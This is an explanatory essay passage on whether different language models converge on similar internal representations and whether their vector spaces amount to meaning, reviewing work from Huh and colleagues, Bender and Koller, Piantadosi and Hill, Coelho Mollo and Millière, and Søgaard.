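Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these findings conflict less than they seem to. Looking for an item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items or among 15 million tests agreement at very different distances, so a pair of models can pass one test and fail the other. The paper also questions whether the CKA trend disappears. In one model family, correcting the best score across layers turned a positive trend with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When the researchers chose the layer in advance, CKA still rose with the size of the language model. They therefore consider global convergence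 an open question.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues tried to test global structure without comparing distances. They linked all the items in each space into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that both networks shared. Better models shared more links, but agreement weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths. The overlap is weaker evidence about the global layout than it sounds, because Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour.

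Text models are much more alike in their broad layout than in its details. Wu and Khosla compared the distances between sentences in 16 models, and found a correlation of about 0.53 over all pairs but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. That is almost the reverse of the 2021 prediction. Some of the drop is expected, because distances among close neighbours differ little and small errors can change their order. When Wu and Khosla grouped sentences by meaning instead of closeness, the correlation was 0.50 within groups of paraphrases and 0.48 across unrelated sentences, so the models share more than the topic of a sentence.

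### A shared world or shared data?

Models might agree because they represent the same world, or just because they learned from the same web pages. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), one of several studies that compare "independently trained" models, acknowledges that models at the current scale can't be trained on fully separate data.

Comparing pictures with text avoids the most direct overlap in data, because a text model can't have copied from pixels. In one example from Huh and colleagues, the arrangement of colours in language models was similar to one based on which colours occur together in photographs, and both resembled the way people perceive colours. But people tend to photograph and write about the same things, so pictures and text from the web share people's choices about what to record, as well as the world they describe.

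The design of the models can also make them similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. One likely reason is that untrained transformers mostly pass on their input tokens, so sentences that share words look similar in all of them. A high score between trained models therefore isn't enough to show that training made them similar. The result depends on the measure, though. *Displacement Geometry* compares the steps between vectors and reports almost no similarity between untrained models.

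*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that three of four models reliably grouped words on related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that look different. This suggests that the models share something closer to patterns of word use than to a deeper notion of meaning.

The two explanations can both be true. Huh and colleagues' own proof is about models that learn which things occur together. If ships and harbours occur together in texts because they do in the world, a model that learns the texts' statistics also learns something about the world. Separating the two explanations would require texts whose statistics differ from those of the world they describe.

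### What attention adds

Many of these shapes don't require attention. Word2vec has no attention, yet Karkada and colleagues found the circle of months and the curve of years in vectors of that type, and could read geographical coordinates from them with a linear probe. But word2vec gives "bank" the same vector in every sentence.

Models without attention can also produce word vectors that depend on context. In 2018, a system called ELMo did this with recurrent networks. State-space models, such as Mamba, also read a text in order and update a fixed-size memory at each token. When such a model reaches "bank" in "She moored the boat at the bank", its memory can contain information about "boat", which changes the vector for "bank".

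The resulting vectors seem to have a lot in common with a transformer's. In *Towards Universality*, Junxuan Wang and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare a Mamba model with a transformer and found that most features in one had a similar feature in the other. They also found that Mamba has a counterpart to the transformer's induction heads. Matching features is an imperfect test, since even two autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features.

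How attention works may also matter. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer* compared three decoders with the encoder of FLAN-T5, in which tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. By CKA, the decoders resembled one another more than they resembled the encoder, but neighbour overlap didn't separate the two types. FLAN-T5 was also trained on a different task, so the difference in attention may not be the cause.

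The clearest advantage of attention is exact recall. Suppose a model has to repeat a list of random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Each token carries about 16.6 bits of information. A memory matrix of 128 by 128 numbers, with 16 bits each, holds 262,144 bits, so it can store at most about 15,800 of these tokens. A real model has many of these matrices, but their total size stays the same as the text grows. An attention layer's cache has no fixed limit because it gains a new key and value with every token.

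In practice, interference causes errors long before a fixed-size memory is full. *Repeat After Me* (Samy Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) found that trained transformers were much better than state-space models at copying text from a prompt and looking things up in it. The hybrid models described earlier therefore keep some layers that can look up earlier tokens directly. These errors matter less for ordinary prose than for random tokens, because much of it is predictable and the gist is often enough.

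## Does a semantic space amount to meaning?

Two models can arrange their vectors in much the same way even if neither arrangement refers to anything outside the models. Researchers disagree about whether a semantic space amounts to meaning. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the participating language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

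Some of the disagreement is about the word "meaning". Suppose someone says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Part of the sentence's meaning is in relations between words. If "bat" is the animal, a mammal is stuck in the window. Another part is reference, the link between the word "bat" and actual bats. A third is what the speaker intends. For example, the speaker may intend to talk about the animal rather than a cricket bat, and perhaps to get somebody to open the window.

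A semantic space can represent how words relate to each other, but it has more trouble representing what they refer to. If you turn the earlier square of seasons by 90 degrees, winter lands where spring was and every dot product stays the same, so the dot products can't show which vector stands for winter. A vector for "snow" near one corner would identify winter, but only if something already connected the word "snow" with actual snow. Stevan Harnad made a similar point in 1990 with the example of someone who knows no Chinese and has a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, where each definition leads only to more words they don't understand.

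### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning. By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks, sounds or bytes. They define meaning as a set of pairs:

(expression, communicative intent that people can use it to evoke)

Bender and Koller argue that understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants opened. Text contains only the expressions, so they conclude that no amount of text is enough to learn the intents.

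Their best-known example has two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A explains how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus gets by with "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in similar conversations. Later, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has no idea what sticks or bears are, so it can't help.

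When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would give sensible advice, so the bear question is no longer a good test. Their point about reference holds up better. However well the octopus used the word "coconut", it couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

It's also hard to see what a text-only model could do that would count against the argument. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate without paired texts. They write that if these became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that one could then conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

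A model can sometimes learn things that aren't stated in its training data, as the Othello network did with the board. But the moves in a game determine the board, while nothing about the word "coconut" determines what a coconut looks like. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises a related proof by Merrill and colleagues. The assertions in a text can be enough to emulate meaning if the language is transparent in a strict sense. If the same expression can have different values in different contexts, as "I" and "here" do, there may be no program that can emulate meaning from assertions.

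### Meaning as a role

*Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) rejects the assumption that reference determines meaning. "Justice" has a meaning but no object to point at, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. People also know what "postage stamp" means without having considered everything it could apply to, since a stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter to have the letter delivered. When credit cards appeared, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because "stamp" is connected to "payment".

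Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. Piantadosi and Hill argue that text contains clues to these roles because people used their concepts to write it, much as the moon's movements contain clues to gravity. It follows that describing a model's training data or architecture isn't enough to rule out meaning in the model. Researchers have to examine how its internal states relate to one another, and the geometry of the vectors is one record of those relations. On this view, the octopus knows part of the meaning of "coconut" but is missing the part about how coconuts look. Similarly, people who didn't know that water is H₂O knew only part of the meaning of "water".

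These examples show that some words have meaning without a referent, but not that "dog" could mean what it does without any connection to dogs. Hilary Putnam's example of elms and beeches suggests that it couldn't. Many people can't tell the two trees apart, so the words play nearly the same role in their thinking, yet "elm" still refers to elms when they use it. Xie and Alanwar give Putnam's explanation that the community includes experts who can tell the difference. So the relations inside one person's head, or one model, don't always determine what a word refers to. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they treat reference as one optional part of a word's role.

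### Carrying information and using it

Even if the vectors contain the right relations, those relations may not explain what the model does. Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, says that a vector carries semantic information if it correlates with a fact about meaning. The vectors for "Switzerland" and "Cambodia" meet this condition, because the step from each to its nationality word is similar. Understanding also requires that the meanings of a system's internal states explain its behavior.

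Titus argues that language models probably don't meet this condition. People use words systematically, so patterns of words correlate with patterns of meaning. A program that tracks only the word patterns will therefore write text that looks as if it tracked the meanings. Both sides accept this correlation, so Titus prefers the explanation that needs only word patterns.

One of the paper's examples is an experiment about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. People tend to judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bhatia (2017) found that the average vector for Linda's description was closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller" in three sets of word vectors, and suggested that similar vectors might underlie human judgments. Titus replies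 that such descriptions occur more often near the word "feminist", so the result doesn't require a representation of what a feminist is.

Titus accepts that interventions could provide better evidence, but only if they show that the meanings of the internal states explain the model's behaviour better than statistics about words do. Many of the interventions described earlier don't clearly meet this standard. For example, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer about legs to 6, but word statistics could also explain this, because texts connect ants with the number six.

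The Othello network is a stronger case, because changing its record of the board changed its predicted moves to match, even for positions that no legal game could produce. Its training games contained no such positions, so the altered board explains the network's predictions better than statistics about which moves follow which. Addition is another good candidate, because a model that adds angles on number circles is following a relation between numbers. But Othello and addition have exact rules, and it's much harder to test "justice" or "feminist" as cleanly.

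### What would make a vector refer?

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) asks Harnad's question about vectors. Researchers call a word "grounded" when it is connected to any of five things: objects in the world, sights and movements, other words, a shared understanding between speakers, or a store of facts. The paper argues that only the connection to the world solves the problem. If a model links "dog" to an image of a dog, something still has to make that image about dogs. The paper allows an exception for words like "and", whose meaning may consist entirely of the inferences they permit.

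Their theory, which a journal published in revised form in 2026, sets two conditions for an internal state to refer to something:

1. The state carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying that information helped the system.

Suppose a chatbot has an internal state that is active when a text is about Paris. The model learns from the writing of people who have visited the city, so the state carries second-hand information about it. Developers then train the model to give accurate answers. If the state survives this training because it helps the model get facts about Paris right, then tracking Paris is its function, and it meets both conditions. The second condition also makes error possible, because a state can fail at tracking Paris only if that is its function, and mere correlation with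 Paris doesn't give it one.

Neither condition requires a body. People refer to quarks and ancient cities that they know only from books and instruments. In a later summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that attaching a language model to a robot doesn't help if a separate system controls the movements, because the model's states still have the same history. They also suggest, more tentatively, that in restricted domains such as board games, predicting text can be enough without feedback.

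Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, doubts that feedback matters this much, because it mainly controls a model's output and earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities without it. The objection is weaker than it seems, since training can select a state by preserving it as well as by changing it. But Coelho Mollo and Millière still need to show that a particular state survived because of what it tracks.

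A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. But the two claim only that a model's states can refer, not that the model understands. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks why reference would matter if it doesn't amount to understanding. Reference would at least remove one common reason for denying that a model understands, namely that nothing in it is about the world.

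Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) have a simpler account, in which a community has already given its words their referents and a model trained on the community's texts inherits them. Most people can refer to the mathematician Peano for the same reason. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts this but points out that history alone doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris, France, from Paris, Texas. Rhee holds that the model also needs internal structure that context can activate selectively, and takes interpretability findings as indirect evidence of a derivative kind of reference, which differs from the human kind.

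### Five positions and a sixth

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five positions and proposes another:

| Position | Does the model capture relations between words? | Do its words refer? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only syntax | No | No | Bender and Koller |
| Only relations | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Matching structure | Yes | Yes, because its space is laid out like what it describes | Søgaard's earlier work |
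| Chains of use | Yes | Yes, because it learned from people who use the words to refer | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| Feedback | Yes | Only in chatbots | Coelho Mollo and Millière |
| Both sources | Yes | Yes, through structure and chains of use | Søgaard |

Two of these labels are too neat. Piantadosi and Hill don't exclude reference, and Coelho Mollo and Millière don't restrict it entirely to chatbots.

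Søgaard's main evidence for matching structure is that programs can line up the word vectors of two languages without a dictionary. An old objection is that shared structure is trivial, since you can find it between almost any two collections if you have enough freedom to choose the relations. Søgaard replies that cosine distance fixes the relations in advance. Real spaces are also far less symmetrical than the square of seasons, so usually only a few ways of matching them fit well.

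But lining up English with German, or text with a vision model, only connects one set of representations to another. Søgaard therefore calls this weak reference and distinguishes it from reference to the world. The match between text and pictures is also still rough, as the last section showed.

Søgaard argues that chains of use make reference too easy. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same historical link to Paris as any other model trained on the same text. Søgaard also argues against the feedback view by imagining a language model so good that feedback training changes none of its weights. The models before and after training are identical, yet on that view only the second would refer, which Søgaard finds absurd. A defender could answer that some properties do depend on history, since even a perfect forgery of a banknote isn't money.

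Interpretability experiments can't decide whether reference depends on a model's history, because every probe and intervention would give the same result on both of the identical models. What reference requires in general is a philosophical question. Experiments can show whether an internal state tracks a fact and whether the model uses that state, which matters for conceptual roles, Titus's condition, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's first condition.

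### Context beyond the text

For a transformer, "context" means the surrounding tokens. In *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, Durt calls these tokens co-text and reserves "context" for the whole situation in which people use words. "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, depending on who says it and why. A child can learn the word "cat" from a single example because the child already knows the animal and has some idea of what the adult is doing.

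Durt concludes that language models don't understand language, but rejects the idea that they merely parrot it. People produced the patterns in text while using language in real situations, so the surrounding text, or co-text, can make up for much of the missing context. For example, a story that includes a sarcastic compliment about a paper will often also describe how terrible the paper is.

Durt also argues that adding sensors wouldn't help, because a model would receive their signals as only more data to relate to other data. The same argument may rule out meaning in brains, since a brain also receives only nerve signals. Another commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary asks how the chemicals in our own skulls acquire meaning. If they acquire it because people live and act among the things that cause their nerve signals, a machine might be able to do the same.

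*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that language models' outputs mean nothing, however useful they are, because the models lack the intentions that give words meaning. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in the window, mistakes it for the animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Most people would judge that what Sita said is false, so Sita's intention must help determine what the sentence meant. The paper extends this point to all words, because the same sounds could belong to many languages. For example, "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but not in Canada.

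Interpretability research bears on part of this question. A model's vector at "bat" can clearly match the animal sense, and Claude chose "rabbit" for a rhyme before writing the line. An internal state like these could determine which kind of bat a sentence is about. Piantadosi and Hill count something similar as a form of intention. But speakers normally want someone to understand something, and such a state falls short of that.

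### Learning from pictures, feedback and action

The octopus argument no longer applies directly to many current models, because they learn from more than text. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with photographs or with signs of whether communication succeeded, so an octopus that also had labelled photographs might well be able to identify the coconut.

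Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on pictures doesn't guarantee reference, because a model could learn patterns among pixels without representing anything beyond them. They find learning to act more promising, and point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which train on images, language and movements together. Training preserves some of these models' internal states because they help the robot bring about a particular result in the world.

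Such a robot can still fail to follow instructions. Xie and Alanwar tested a robot-control model that carried out the instructed task in 97% of trials when only the instruction identified the task. When the layout of the scene also indicated a task and the researchers swapped the instruction, the model never followed the new instruction, and a second type of model followed it in 28% of trials. Training on action connects a model to the world, but words may contribute little to that connection if the model can succeed without them.

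### Is fitting the vectors together understanding?

Conceptual role theory offers the best argument for Hinton's claim that fitting the words of a sentence together is understanding it. You can understand "She scrummed him with the frying pan" without anyone pointing to an act of scrumming. If a model can also work out what the verb means from the other words, and can say who was probably hurt and with what, it has much of what we normally look for when we check whether a person has understood. People's grasp of "quark" or "justice" also depends mostly on relations to other concepts. Interventions show that models use intermediate representations of this kind in at least some tasks.

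The best reply is that fitting vectors together is too easy to count as understanding. The attention head in the "river bank" example did it with two numbers per word, and nobody would say that it understood rivers. Hinton's account therefore needs a further condition, such as a minimum level of richness. Søgaard suggests requiring a model's network of concepts to cover a sizeable share of everyday concepts, with relations that people can recognise. This rules out the toy example, and also a water clock, which tracks time without understanding it. But a richer network doesn't answer the objection about reference, because even if the vectors fit together perfectly, something outside the space would still have to connect the word "snow" with actual snow.

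Hinton is largely right about current models if understanding a sentence means working out how its words affect one another and what follows from them, although models do this better on some subjects than on others. If understanding also means knowing which things in the world the sentence is about, a good fit between its words isn't enough. A chatbot may also be connected to those things, but the connection would come from the people who wrote its training text and rated its answers, or from its own cameras and actions.
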